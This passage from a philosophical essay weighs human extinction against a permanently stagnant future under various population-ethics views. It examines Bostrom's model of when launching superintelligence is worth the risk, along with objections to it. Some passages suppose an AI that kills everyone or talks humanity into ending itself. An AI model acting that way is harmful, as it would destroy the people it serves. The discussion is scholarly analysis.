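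The problem with ranking outcomes by their highest achievements is that it ignores misery. A miserable stagnant world would rank above a happy one if it produced one finer poet. Parfit himself thought that perfectionists must reject the view, which he associated with Nietzsche, that preventing great suffering matters less than creating or preserving the best things in life.

Averaging achievement across a species' history gives a different result, and Mogensen concludes that perfectionism may then rank extinction above a long decline. He finds it plausible that later work of lower quality can make an artistic career worse as a whole. For example, Francis Ford Coppola's career might have been a greater achievement if he had stopped making films after *Apocalypse Now*. If the history of a species is like a career, a plateau whose people achieve less than their ancestors could be worse than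 extinction, however comfortable they are. Such a decline may be hard to avoid, because the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is worth more than later repetitions, and a long-lived civilisation may run out of new things to achieve.

The comparison with a career is open to doubt, because Coppola's films are the work of one man, whose life can be judged as a whole, while a plateau consists of separate people. Their modest achievements take nothing away from Bach or from anyone who listens to him. It is also hard to say what counts as human excellence over a million years. Mogensen points out that if excellence means fully developing one's nature, then the Eloi, the feeble-minded descendants of humanity in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*, may not fall short, because they have evolved a nature with less to develop.

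### The zero point and other animals

The total view and several of its rivals depend on where a life stops being worth living, and nobody knows exactly where that is. Mogensen cites a survey in which about 84% of people around the world called themselves very or quite happy. But people may exaggerate their happiness, and even an honest answer doesn't show how much good a life needs to outweigh the bad in it.

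Moving the zero point can reverse a ranking without changing anything about the lives. If the true zero lies 25 points above where we first put it, the good plateau's +20 becomes −5 and the total view favours extinction. If it lies 30 points above, the plateau scores −10¹⁵, as it did with a critical level of 30. Two people can therefore agree on how much worse the plateau is than extinction but disagree about whether its inhabitants have good lives.

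Animals could matter even more. If people on the plateau raised 50 billion farm animals a year, and there were 10 billion human lives a century, there would be 500 animals for every human life. If each animal's welfare were only −0.05, the animals would subtract 25 points per human life, again turning +20 into −5.

People disagree about whether farm animals have lives with negative welfare overall, even in the case of chickens, which make up most of the land vertebrates slaughtered for food. One writer whom Mogensen quotes compares the chickens' conditions to Dante's hell, while two agricultural economists who studied those conditions concluded that chicken farms do not cause suffering on a large scale. Under lexical total utilitarianism, no number of chickens could outweigh the best human lives if those lives contain higher goods and a chicken's life is bad only in lower ones. Many people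 will think this excuses humanity too easily.

Wild animals also complicate the comparison, because people displace them. If their lives are slightly good, human extinction might allow vastly more of them to exist, and on the total view their lives could outweigh a smaller number of much better human lives. If their lives are bad, displacing them adds to the value of human survival. *Questioning the Value of Extinction Risk Reduction* argues that animals dominate the value of today's world and that their average welfare is probably negative. On views with a high critical level, fewer wild animals would be better even if their lives were worth living. So an AI disaster that left the animals alive would have a value well above or below zero, depending on how good or bad their lives are for them, which nobody can yet determine.

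### The rankings compared

The table compares each version of the plateau with extinction. It leaves out future animals, and the second row for the average view assumes that past animals bring the average down to −10.

| View | Good plateau (+20) | Drab plateau (+3) | Miserable plateau (−5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Better | Better | Worse |
| Lexical total | Better | Better | Worse, unless its higher goods outweigh its higher evils |
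| Critical level of 10 | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Critical level of 30 | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Average, past at +5 | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Average, past at −10 | Better | Better | Better |
| Negative utilitarian | Worse | Equal if painless, otherwise worse | Worse |
| Perfectionist, highest peak | Better if anyone surpasses the past, otherwise equal | Equal if it has only muzak and potatoes | Better if anyone surpasses the past, otherwise equal |
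| Perfectionist, average | Worse if people achieve less than their ancestors | Worse | Worse if people achieve less than their ancestors |

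## What extinction and continuation mean for people alive now

Every theory in the table lets people who may never be born affect how good a future is. But many people think extinction would be terrible because it would kill them and everyone they know. Person-affecting views start from this concern. *The Time-Relative Account of Interests* discusses the slogan that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people. In *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius (2009) notes that several theorists have hoped to avoid the repugnant conclusion with such views, since a person who is never born misses nothing.

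### Killing everyone and having no children

If AI killed the 8 billion people alive today, and each would otherwise have lived about 40 more years, they would lose about 320 billion years of life in total. If they instead all chose to have no children and died at the usual ages, they would lose none of those years, but the last people would grow old with nobody younger to feed or nurse them, and many would grieve for children they had wanted. These harms are much smaller than the harm of killing everyone, so on a person-affecting view it matters a great deal how humanity ends.

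*Against Person-Affecting Views* (2009) tests this with a harsher case, in which something sterilises everyone alive. Most people are unhappy about it, but life goes on until the last of them dies. If only effects on particular people count, the bad part is their unhappiness, and a drug that made them all content would remove the objection. The post concludes that the world as a whole matters, not just the people in it. Anyone who still finds this world tragic after everyone has taken the drug has some reason to agree.

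Person-affecting views are also hard to use for comparing a plateau with a flourishing future, because mostly different people would live in each. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Such views seem to permit creating someone with a barely good life instead of someone else with a wonderful one. According to *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views*, philosophers long considered this the most serious objection to these views, but a growing number now accept this implication. Others have developed "wide" versions that avoid it, and on which the plateau could therefore be worse.

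### The asymmetry

Neutrality about creating new people is easier to accept when their lives would be happy. Few people would be neutral about creating a child whose life contained only pain. This difference leads to the procreation asymmetry, the view that adding a life not worth living makes the world worse, but adding a life worth living makes it neither better nor worse.

The asymmetry seems to favour extinction. Mogensen reports an argument by the philosopher Nils Holtug about the last few people on Earth deciding whether to continue the species. A few of their billions of possible descendants would surely be miserable. That misery would count against having descendants, and the happiness of all the others would add nothing in favour. One version of the good plateau has a trillion people at −100 and 99 trillion averaging just over +21. If the happy lives add nothing, it scores −10¹⁴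 and extinction scores 0. Even the flourishing future would score lower than extinction if it contained a single life below zero.

Mogensen's reply depends on what "neutral" means. If adding a happy person is neutral, the resulting world must be neither better than the original, nor worse, nor equally good. It can't be equally good, because if adding a person at welfare 5 and adding the same person at welfare 6 each left the world exactly as good as before, the two results would be equally good. But the second is better for that person and worse for nobody.

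Neutrality of this kind can absorb bad things. In Mogensen's example, a dash stands for someone who never exists:

| World | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | – | – |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 5 |

World B only adds good lives to A, so A is not better than B. World C has the same people as B, but Csaba gains four units while Beom-seok loses two, so C is plausibly better than B. If A were better than C, it would also be better than B, which it is not. So A is not better than C, even though C contains a life that is not worth living. If A stands for painless extinction and C for a mixed future, the asymmetry does not imply that extinction is better.

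The reply requires accepting that a bad thing and a neutral thing can add up to something that isn't bad. John Broome finds this so implausible that he gives up neutrality instead.

If adding a good life is neutral, it can also cancel out a benefit to someone else. Suppose Afryea has a welfare level of 5 if she is alone, and 6 in a second world where Beom-seok also lives, at 1. A third world, in which both have 5, is better than the second because it has more welfare and shares it equally. But the third world only adds a good life to the first, so it is not better than the first. The second world therefore isn't better than the first either, even though Afryea is better off in it. Mogensen concludes that people who accept the asymmetry may have trouble showing that survival is better than extinction, even if every future life is worth living.

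The problem may go further. If Afryea's extra unit stands for the years people gain by not being killed, and those people go on to have descendants, the view does not imply that sparing them is better. Hardly anyone drawn to person-affecting views wants this result. They could still condemn the killing as a violation of a duty, but that judgment would not come from how they rank outcomes.

David Benatar, a philosopher who thinks that people should stop having children, applies a similar asymmetry within a single life. He holds that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy that absence, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody exists who is deprived of it. On this view, any life with some pain in it is a net harm to the person who lives it, however happy it is otherwise. Mogensen finds the same flaw in this argument. If pleasures are neutral in the absorbing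 sense, they may offset a pain without counting as a benefit.

### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. On what Torres calls the equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process makes people suffer or cuts their lives short. On "further-loss" views, being extinct is an additional loss. On "pro-extinctionist" views, being extinct is better than continuing to exist, though most people who hold such views reject killing as a way to get there.

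Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone. With 8 billion people alive, the second war would kill 80 million more. On the equivalence view, those additional deaths are the only thing that makes it worse. Parfit held a further-loss view and thought those last deaths mattered most.

In 2025 Torres applied the equivalence view and further-loss views to superintelligence. Suppose an AI persuades everyone, by good arguments and without pressure, to have no children, and humanity dies out over about 120 years. People who hold the equivalence view would not object, while those who hold a further-loss view would still consider it an enormous tragedy. If the AI instead attacks with drones or engineered diseases, nearly everyone agrees that the result is dreadful.

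Even people who hold the equivalence view disagree about whether an instant, painless and unexpected extinction would harm anyone. Followers of Epicurus think death cannot harm the person who dies, because nobody is left to harm. Mogensen notes that the more common view is that death harms people by depriving them of the good life they would otherwise have had.

Torres accepts a version of the equivalence view and still thinks it is important to prevent a catastrophe that kills everyone, because the murder of 8 billion people would be a horror too large for anyone to imagine properly. So one can oppose a reckless AI project without believing that we owe anything to unborn generations. However, the equivalence view gives no reason to prefer a stagnant world whose people are content to a gradual and voluntary extinction.

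### Forty years or 1,400

Counting only people alive now can also support building superintelligence, because they will all die otherwise. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who can have a dangerous operation or wait and face a small daily risk of death that adds up. He thinks this fits better than the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which refusing to play is safe.

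His go/no-go model compares 40 years of remaining life with 1,400, and both figures are rough but reasonable. The 40 years are global life expectancy, about 73, minus the median age, a little over 30. The 1,400 years come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. Someone who always faced that rate would live about 1/0.0007 years on average. These figures put the limit on the risk of killing everyone at about 97%. The limit rises to 98.6% if life after a successful launch is also twice as good, and to 99.7% if it is ten times as good.

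On these figures, a plateau gives people alive now less than 3% of the life that success would give them. So even if we ignore future generations, a plateau can still be called nearly as bad as extinction. The loss is then the extra years that existing people would have lived, rather than the additional people who would have existed.

### Choosing when to launch

Few people face a choice between launching now and never launching. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that safety work shrinks the risk by a constant proportion each year, and calculates the launch date that gives people alive today the longest expected lives. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which the risk shrinks. His formula amounts to a rule to launch as soon as the risk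 is no higher than

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the rule is to launch when the risk falls to about 19%. At that point, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during the year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would lose as many lives in expectation as it saved.

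The table gives the best delay when the risk starts at 50%. The middle column adds a pure time preference of 3% a year, so a year of life counts for less the further off it is. The last column also assumes that life after launch is twice as good.

| Yearly cut in risk | No time preference | 3% time preference | 3%, and life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch | Launch at once |
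| 1% | Launch at once | 29.1 years | Launch at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years |

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch, because fast progress soon completes the safety work and slow progress means waiting gains little. Time preference matters most when progress is slow. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only about 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk worth taking then falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after launch is twice as good, that limit rises to about 72%.

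People may also value extra years less the more they already have. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. With a typical estimate of this effect from health economics, the 6.7-year delay in the table becomes 8.4 years. Even after this longer wait, Bostrom puts the risk that the launch would kill everyone at about 21%.

A more detailed model takes into account that safety research will probably go fastest once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. Under this model, it is best to develop AGI quickly and then delay its launch. In one scenario, AGI is five years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan is then to hold the finished system back for 1.3 years. If developers can also speed up the earlier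 work, the best launch date is 3.7 years before AGI would normally have arrived.

The best launch date differs from person to person. By the simple rule, if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, someone with 10 years left to live should want a launch once the risk falls to about 48%, and someone with 70 years left once it falls to about 11%. The old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose, so giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch.

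Bostrom considers an opposing view that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little. That view would favour the young and a later date for advanced AI. He suspects that it seems plausible only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Even under those conditions, many people want to go on living. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

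He also explains how a delay could last forever without anyone intending it. A swimmer at the edge of cold water can keep deciding to go in a minute later. If the people who control the launch are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may likewise have its own reasons to wait.

The paper leaves out future generations, digital minds that might matter morally, and several stranger possibilities, such as our living in a simulation. Bostrom says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy.

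### If long lives do not come, or come anyway

The 97% limit depends mostly on the longevity assumption, and it falls to one in three if people gain only 20 years. An average also doesn't show who gains. If only 3% of people receive the treatment and the rest keep their 40 years, average remaining life after a successful launch is about 81 years. Under the model, a risk of up to about 50% is then still acceptable, although 97% of people would face that risk without gaining any years.

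Ordinary medical research might also extend lives without superintelligence, though more slowly. If there is a 10% chance that it will give people alive today the same 1,400 years, expected life without superintelligence rises to 176 years and the limit falls to 87%. At 50%, the limit is about 49%. Critics complain that Bostrom never estimates this chance, despite modelling much else in detail.

He does think that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AI, because fewer people would die during the wait than now die in 10 years. He has also told critics that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make delay less harmful, but that progress has been slow so far. That is a fair reply about timing, but the 97% figure still depends on a forecast about medicine that the paper does not make.

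Critics also point out that a failed launch need not mean death, since an AI that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could instead keep them miserable for that long. Suppose a launch has an 80% chance of giving everyone now alive 1,400 good years and a 20% chance of giving them 1,400 bad ones, each four times as bad as a good year is good. The launch is then worth 0.8 × 1,400 − 0.2 × 4 × 1,400 = 0 good years, less than the 40 that people have without it. If the 20% risk were of painless death instead, the launch would be worth 1,120 good years.

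### Other people's deaths, and the people who come after

Bostrom notes that the risk in his model can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The model then treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% their 1,400 years. Average remaining life is 42 years in both cases, slightly more than the 40 years expected without advanced AI. Critics call the plan monstrous. They add that anyone who cares even a little about later generations should consider the gamble worse than the plan, since the plan's survivors could have children.

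He replies that the 97% figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, and was never meant as a level of risk people should accept. He also thinks that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when the chances are equal. The first point is correct, but the comparison applies at any level of risk. Under the model that supports launching at a 21% risk, a one-in-five chance of killing everyone is no worse than the certain killing of one person in five.

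Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper does not mention consent. He grants that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom responds to a similar complaint, that the comparison with surgery ignores the patient's wishes. He answers that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that studying the trade-offs can inform the decision whoever makes it. But a patient risks only their own life, whereas whoever launches superintelligence also risks the lives of people who would have refused.

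Haggstrom also doubts that most people want what the model maximises. He expects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, because people want their children to have good lives and the world to go on. Bostrom thinks that concern for family roughly cancels out, because the young, who can wait longer, also love parents and grandparents who cannot. He accepts that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has not done. He also doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth, and treats it as one of several theories that each get some weight in a "moral parliament".

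The weight given to that voice makes a large difference. Under the simplest model, any earlier generation with 40 years left to live should have risked humanity's survival for a 3% chance of living 1,400 years. If one had, probably nobody now alive would have been born. One reader of the paper reran the model assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a starting risk of 50% and safety work that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that sacrifice moves the launch from about 9 years away to nearly 20, and lowers the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

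## Reasons to want humanity to continue that do not count welfare

The wish for the world to go on, which Bostrom leaves for a separate analysis, doesn't have to depend on how happy later people would be. Several philosophers explain it in other ways, some by what people already value and want to keep, and others by the work people have begun and not finished. These explanations lead to different views of permanent stagnation, because a world that never improves could keep a great deal of what people value but would leave much of the work undone.

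### Living with nobody to follow

Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, asks readers to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects most people to be deeply dismayed, even though they won't be there to see it, and few to calculate whether the end of all love and creativity would outweigh the end of all torture and injustice. He also expects many to lose interest in what they now do. Cancer researchers, for example, work towards a cure that may be decades away, and that they may not live to see, but that would help people for centuries. They would have much less reason to carry on if everyone else were about to die too.

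Part of this dismay concerns loved ones who would die young. To set that part aside, Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have been infertile for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, yet most of the characters become apathetic, and even music, food and sex lose much of their appeal. Scheffler finds it plausible that real people would also lose confidence in many of their activities. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, where "afterlife" means that other people live on after one's own death.

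He argues that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival. Nearly everyone now alive will be dead within a century, and people do not treat this as a catastrophe. But they would regard universal infertility as one, although it need not shorten anyone's life. If he is right, Bostrom's model leaves out something important even to the people it counts, because it measures their interests only by the length and quality of their own lives.

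A less flattering explanation is that the characters in the novel perhaps suffer only from disappointed hopes, because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. Scheffler replies that people who had always known they were the last generation would probably have lacked confidence from the start. People might also dread growing old with nobody to look after them, but he finds it incredible that a supply of caregiving robots would make them calm about the end of humanity. Both replies seem right to me, though Scheffler admits they are guesses about an imagined world, and experiments on how people judge events after death can test only part of them. He also grants that people in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain, and that their friendships would probably still matter to them.

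An AI that killed everyone without warning would leave nobody time to lose confidence in the value of their activities. Scheffler's argument covers this case only if that value depends on whether humanity actually continues, not just on people's belief that it will. He thinks most people tacitly accept this, because they would not be satisfied with a drug that made them falsely believe in humanity's survival. He finds the claim convincing for cancer research but is less certain about intellectual work, which might be just as valuable if humanity were about to end.

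An unchanging world would meet most of the needs Scheffler describes. People there could raise children, keep up traditions and write for readers not yet born. It would not have to last for ever. Scheffler thinks people need humanity to survive for a long and indefinite time after them, and that they hardly know how to think about its eventual end. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart, and the scene is funny because that day is billions of years off.

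In his example of cancer research, nobody would find the cure if medicine never improved, and researchers who knew this would have as little reason to continue as if the asteroid were coming. People who build schools or reform courts would have more reason to continue, since later generations would still benefit. So a plateau that people knew to be permanent would take away some of the purposes that extinction would, but far fewer.

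### Keeping what already has value

Scheffler thinks that valuing something almost always involves wanting it to last. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen built a form of conservatism on a similar thought. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when people could replace them with something more valuable. People may value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of their relation to it. Cohen also suggests, more briefly, that people should accept some things as given. According to a review of his book *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the bias is not absolute. Its justification is still in dispute. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable* (2021), Nebel distinguishes three possible justifications and finds problems with two of them.

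Replacing humanity with artificial beings whose lives were slightly better would be an improvement on the total view, but Cohen's bias is a reason to oppose it. The bias is no reason to oppose curing everyone's diseases, because that destroys nothing of value. Someone with this bias therefore has reason to prefer a plateau only over certain radical improvements, chiefly those that replace people or change them beyond recognition. Even then, a large enough gain might outweigh the bias. If the bias required a replacement to be three times as good (an invented figure), it would still permit one that was 400 times as good, the ratio of the flourishing future to the plateau in the earlier worked example.

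A plateau might also not preserve what conservatives value. If technology alone stops advancing, languages, religions and styles of art could all change completely within 10,000 years. A richer and more inventive civilisation might preserve them better.

*On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) considers the view that humanity as a species has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response is to sustain it. As Mogensen explains, Frick bases this value on humanity's unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. The view would explain why many people want humanity to continue indefinitely but don't want to make the population at any one time as large as possible. It doesn't require progress, and a stagnant civilization of one billion people would satisfy it about as well as one of 10 billion, provided they kept those capacities.

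Frick's approach is attractive partly because it seems to explain why extinction is bad without claiming that extra happy lives make the world better. Mogensen doubts that it can. If adding people is neutral in the absorbing sense, the births needed for humanity to survive could cancel out the value of its survival. But this objection is about how to rank outcomes, while Frick asks what moral reasons people have to ensure humanity's survival. Someone could have a reason to look after a valuable thing without showing that it makes the world as a whole better.

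Mogensen also asks whether humanity deserves this kind of care. The philosopher Robert Nozick wrote that, after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be a special tragedy. Humans also destroy other things that a conservative should want to keep. Over the past 500 years, mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians have died out at rates at least as high as those behind the five great mass extinctions, and the losses could reach a similar scale within about 300 years. New species may eventually evolve, but that is little comfort to someone who values the existing ones. A plateau that kept today's industry going for a million years would preserve humanity but destroy much of the living world. People who value species and ecosystems for their own sake would therefore have conservative reasons both for and against wanting humanity to continue.

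### A duty to continue

Drawing on the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, Riedener (2021) reaches a similar conclusion in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*. Riedener focuses on human-caused extinction that leaves no other intelligent beings in humanity's place.

His first argument is from natural law. Aquinas held that God's plan for human beings shows in their natural inclinations, which are to preserve themselves, to have and educate children, and to know the truth about God. An individual may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to reproduce. If humanity wiped itself out, it would fail in this duty and in every other part of its purpose, with no chance to try again.

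Another argument appeals to humility. For Aquinas, decisions about life and death belong to God, and the worst sin is the pride of reaching for powers that are not ours. People who destroyed humanity with a technology they could not control would have overestimated their mastery of it, and would also have prevented an enormous number of lives. Riedener adds that humans, in Aquinas's view, are the only bodily creatures made in God's image. A world without them would lack a kind of goodness that no number of other animals, however contented, could make up for.

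Riedener argues that Christians who believe God would not let humanity die out should still take precautions, just as they still stop at red lights. Good intentions are not enough either. Aquinas allows people to cause a foreseen harm only if the harmful act is necessary and the good they aim at is proportionate to the harm. A lecturer who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to avoid being late for a meeting does wrong, even without intending harm. Riedener takes a similar view of developing dangerous technologies without taking precautions that would require little sacrifice. Since avoiding self-inflicted extinction is a duty not to do wrong, Christians can't fulfill it by giving more to the poor.

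People in a permanently stagnant world could have children, teach them and seek God without new technology, as people did in the thirteenth century. The argument from humility also supports caution about powerful inventions. Riedener thinks that people who are not religious can accept versions of these arguments if they believe that humanity has a special value and a proper role with limits. But a secular reader would need a reason to follow a natural inclination to reproduce other than that God implanted it.

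### Finishing what people have begun

Keeping humanity as it is would disappoint anyone who sees its history as a story that has hardly started. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett did not think the happiness of possible people gave anyone a reason to create them, but in 1978 he still felt that "it would be a shame if the story stopped soon", because it has been exciting and some of its long-term endeavours are unfinished. He treated this largely as a personal preference. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, tries to turn it into a reason other people could share.

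Knutzen distinguishes two ways in which a shared activity can be worth continuing. Art has no final goal, so it makes sense to want people to keep making it but not to want them to complete it. Science has a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to it. He calls the value of carrying on "perpetuation-value" and the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal "progress-value". Extinction would destroy both. People who think humanity has unfinished business are concerned with progress-value.

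He compares such projects to a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. The early runners never see the finish, but they share in the victory if the team wins. People who take no part in science can also think it important that someone eventually understands nature.

Not every unfinished task gives humanity a reason to continue. Knutzen thinks the fight against hunger and injustice is often more urgent than science, but that it gives people reasons only to treat one another well for as long as they exist. Nobody would prolong the species just to make sure its members had enough to eat, but finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere might be a reason to prolong it.

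A plateau can fail this test even if everyone on it has a good life. Knutzen imagines that, in a million years, physical limits stop cultural progress. People still enjoy friendship, make art and contemplate the quantum world, so their lives may be full of meaning. But the history they belong to has become less meaningful, because nothing new will come of it. He also compares a long future in which culture never achieves much with a shorter one in which humanity reaches its full potential. Average welfare is the same in both, so the longer one has more in total. He considers the shorter one more meaningful, and thinks it could be rational to choose it for that reason.

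An example with invented figures shows how far this differs from the wish to keep what exists. Suppose that science is 40% complete. If humanity dies out now, it stays at 40%. If humanity reaches a plateau and learns a little more with the instruments it already has, science gets to 45%. In a flourishing future, it gets to 100%. The plateau achieves only a twelfth of what remained, but on Frick's view, the plateau could preserve everything that gives humanity its final value.

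Even so, the wish to see humanity's work completed gives no reason to prefer immediate extinction to a plateau. Both outcomes leave the work equally unfinished if no further progress is possible, and the plateau is better if any is. Restrictions wide enough to cause a plateau would stop much of the work Knutzen wants completed, but later generations might resume it if the plateau ended.

One worry about Knutzen's view is that the pattern of history may have no value for anyone. People could form a chain of lights that would look beautiful from space, but this would be pointless if nobody ever saw it. Knutzen replies that science is different because it pursues something worth having and gives meaning to the lives of those who take part. He admits that this will not persuade someone who thinks only welfare matters. Masny (2025) argues in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures* that if meaning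 in a species' history works like meaning in a person's life, the reasons it gives to prevent extinction differ substantially from those Knutzen describes.

The comparison with a person's life could also make a plateau look less bad. Knutzen quotes Susan Wolf's remark that once a life is meaningful enough, a person may have no self-interested reason to add more meaning to it. If the same is true of humanity, it might lose rather little by stopping once it understood evolution, relativity and the genome. I doubt many scientists would accept this about their own fields.

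Knutzen accepts an odd consequence of his view, that unfinished business would give humanity no reason to continue once it had completed all its worthwhile projects. AI that finished physics within a decade would bring that day closer. He answers that extinction can be bad for several reasons, and that his view explains only part of what is bad about it.

Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that letting humanity die out, even if everyone alive agreed to it, would wrong earlier people who gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. If humanity stagnated but remained contented, the sacrifices of parents and soldiers who wanted their descendants to live in peace would still have been worthwhile, though less so the sacrifices people made for discoveries that never came. Knutzen is sceptical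 of such obligations to the dead, but his own argument does not depend on them.

### Successors with other values or other minds

People living in a plateau that lasted a million years might find today's values incomprehensible or repellent. Scheffler thinks most people hope that later generations will share their most important values. Having successors is comforting partly because one can imagine being at home among them. He compares a future with such people to a party one had to leave early, and a future without them to a gathering of strangers. But he also thinks people care about the survival of human beings as such, even though they know that values will change in ways they would not welcome.

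MacAskill's scenarios, in which AI permanently fixes a society's values, would satisfy this wish for familiarity better than any free society could, but they would also preserve every moral mistake that society holds. Mogensen describes another criterion, which counts future beings as part of humanity if their values changed for good reasons, however strange they have become. That seems a better test of whether successors deserve our support, but it gives up much of what conservatives wanted to keep.

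Scheffler briefly considers a new species of nonhuman persons that appears just as humans die out. He thinks this might offer some consolation, depending on what these beings were like and how their history related to ours. He doubts it would seem as good as human survival, because people would not feel the same personal connection to it. AI successors trained on human writing would at least have a history related to ours.

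For conservatives, similarity matters most. Mogensen imagines a future with no biological humans but billions of computer emulations whose minds and virtual bodies are much like ours. A conservative could count these as human but would presumably exclude descendants who had become radically alien. *‘Humanity’* observes that Frick asks what the survival of humanity means but gives no positive answer. If humanity is valuable because of its capacities, machines that could think, feel and act morally might have the same kind of value. But Cohen would still regret the loss of humanity, just as the loss of one great painting remains a loss when someone paints another.

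Knutzen's argument is the one machines are most likely to satisfy, since a complete theory of physics is the same theory whoever finds it. It is less clear that machines would count as continuing humanity's work, because Knutzen writes of future human beings carrying it forward, although he says it doesn't matter which ones. If the machines felt nothing and cared about nothing, their discoveries would closely resemble the chain of lights that nobody sees.

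Riedener leaves open whether people who turned themselves into artificial minds would fail in their duty to preserve the species or fulfil their purpose by perfecting their reason. He also asks whether the cosmos would lose its most valuable part or gain a more perfect one.

### If later lives are miserable

The welfare of later people still matters to some extent. In an abstract published by Queen's University, Owen Clifton objects that utilitarians cannot explain why it would be terrible to lose a utopian future but not a dystopian one, since a dystopia may contain more happiness overall. Views that ignore welfare face a similar problem, because if humanity's survival has final value whatever happens, it seems to have that value even in a world of slaves.

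Scheffler's argument gives people reason to want a decent future, not merely a populated one. He writes that people take for granted that human life is "a thriving, ongoing enterprise", and a cancer researcher would take little comfort in successors who spent their lives in torment.

Cohen held that unjust social arrangements do not deserve conservation even if they are valuable in some respect. Mogensen uses this to argue that conservatism cannot justify continuing humanity if the future would contain so much suffering that total utilitarianism favours extinction, because that much suffering is strong evidence that humanity is not valuable on the whole. I think this inference is weak. If a few rulers torment everyone else, the victims do not become less valuable. Their value is a reason to free them, though if nobody ever can, it is hard to see how it could be a reason to create more victims.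 The inference is also weak when total welfare is only slightly below zero. If nobody can say whether lives in a drab, stagnant future are just above or just below zero, humanity's capacities might reasonably decide whether it should continue.

Knutzen compares futures with the same average welfare and leaves open how much weight meaning should have. He allows that welfare might almost always outweigh it. There would then be some reason to value a cruel regime that completed physics, though perhaps a very weak one.

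The Thomist argument is the least flexible. If only God may decide about life and death, people may not end humanity even to prevent misery. Riedener suggests that modern Christians might accept suicide as an expression of self-love in some cases of extreme pain. This exception would let some sufferers decide about their own lives, but not about the lives of everyone else.

### Whether an earlier end is worse

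All these arguments assume that it matters when humanity ends. Humanity will certainly end eventually, and Lenman (2002) argues in *On becoming extinct* that the date makes no difference from an impersonal standpoint, one that favours no particular time.

Suppose one complete history of humanity lasts 300,000 years and another lasts 1.3 million. Both have a beginning, an end and a last generation. The second contains more good lives, but someone who is neutral about adding happy people cannot call it better for that reason. Delaying extinction also doesn't prevent the losses that Scheffler describes, because some generation will still have to bear them.

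According to Scheffler, Lenman thinks each generation has good reasons of its own, which he calls "generation-centred", to want extinction to come later. People want successors who will remember them and care about their work, much as they want children. On this view, the million extra years of a plateau do not make history better from a timeless standpoint, but anyone alive when a dangerous AI is about to start has plenty of reason to prefer the plateau.

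A defender of Frick can reply that valuable things are usually better for lasting longer. Every painting will eventually decay, but burning one today is still worse. Mogensen sees no obstacle to ranking whole histories partly by how long valuable things survive in them. Lenman could answer that an early fire seems worse only because it deprives people who would have enjoyed the painting. The reply therefore works only for someone who already thinks that the painting, or humanity, matters apart from anyone's enjoyment of it.

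Knutzen's view gives a different answer to Lenman. From a timeless standpoint, a history in which people come to understand nature differs from one that breaks off halfway, just as a finished novel differs from an abandoned one. The difference lies in how far the work has got, not the date. This answers Lenman well as long as progress continues, but it gives no reason to want a plateau to continue, since another million years may bring the work no closer to completion.

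The philosopher Cholbi questions whether the reasons to hope that humanity continues are as narrow as Lenman and Scheffler suggest. He argues that people who care only about experiences and consequences, have no wish to conserve anything and feel no personal tie to the future would have at least as much reason for this hope.

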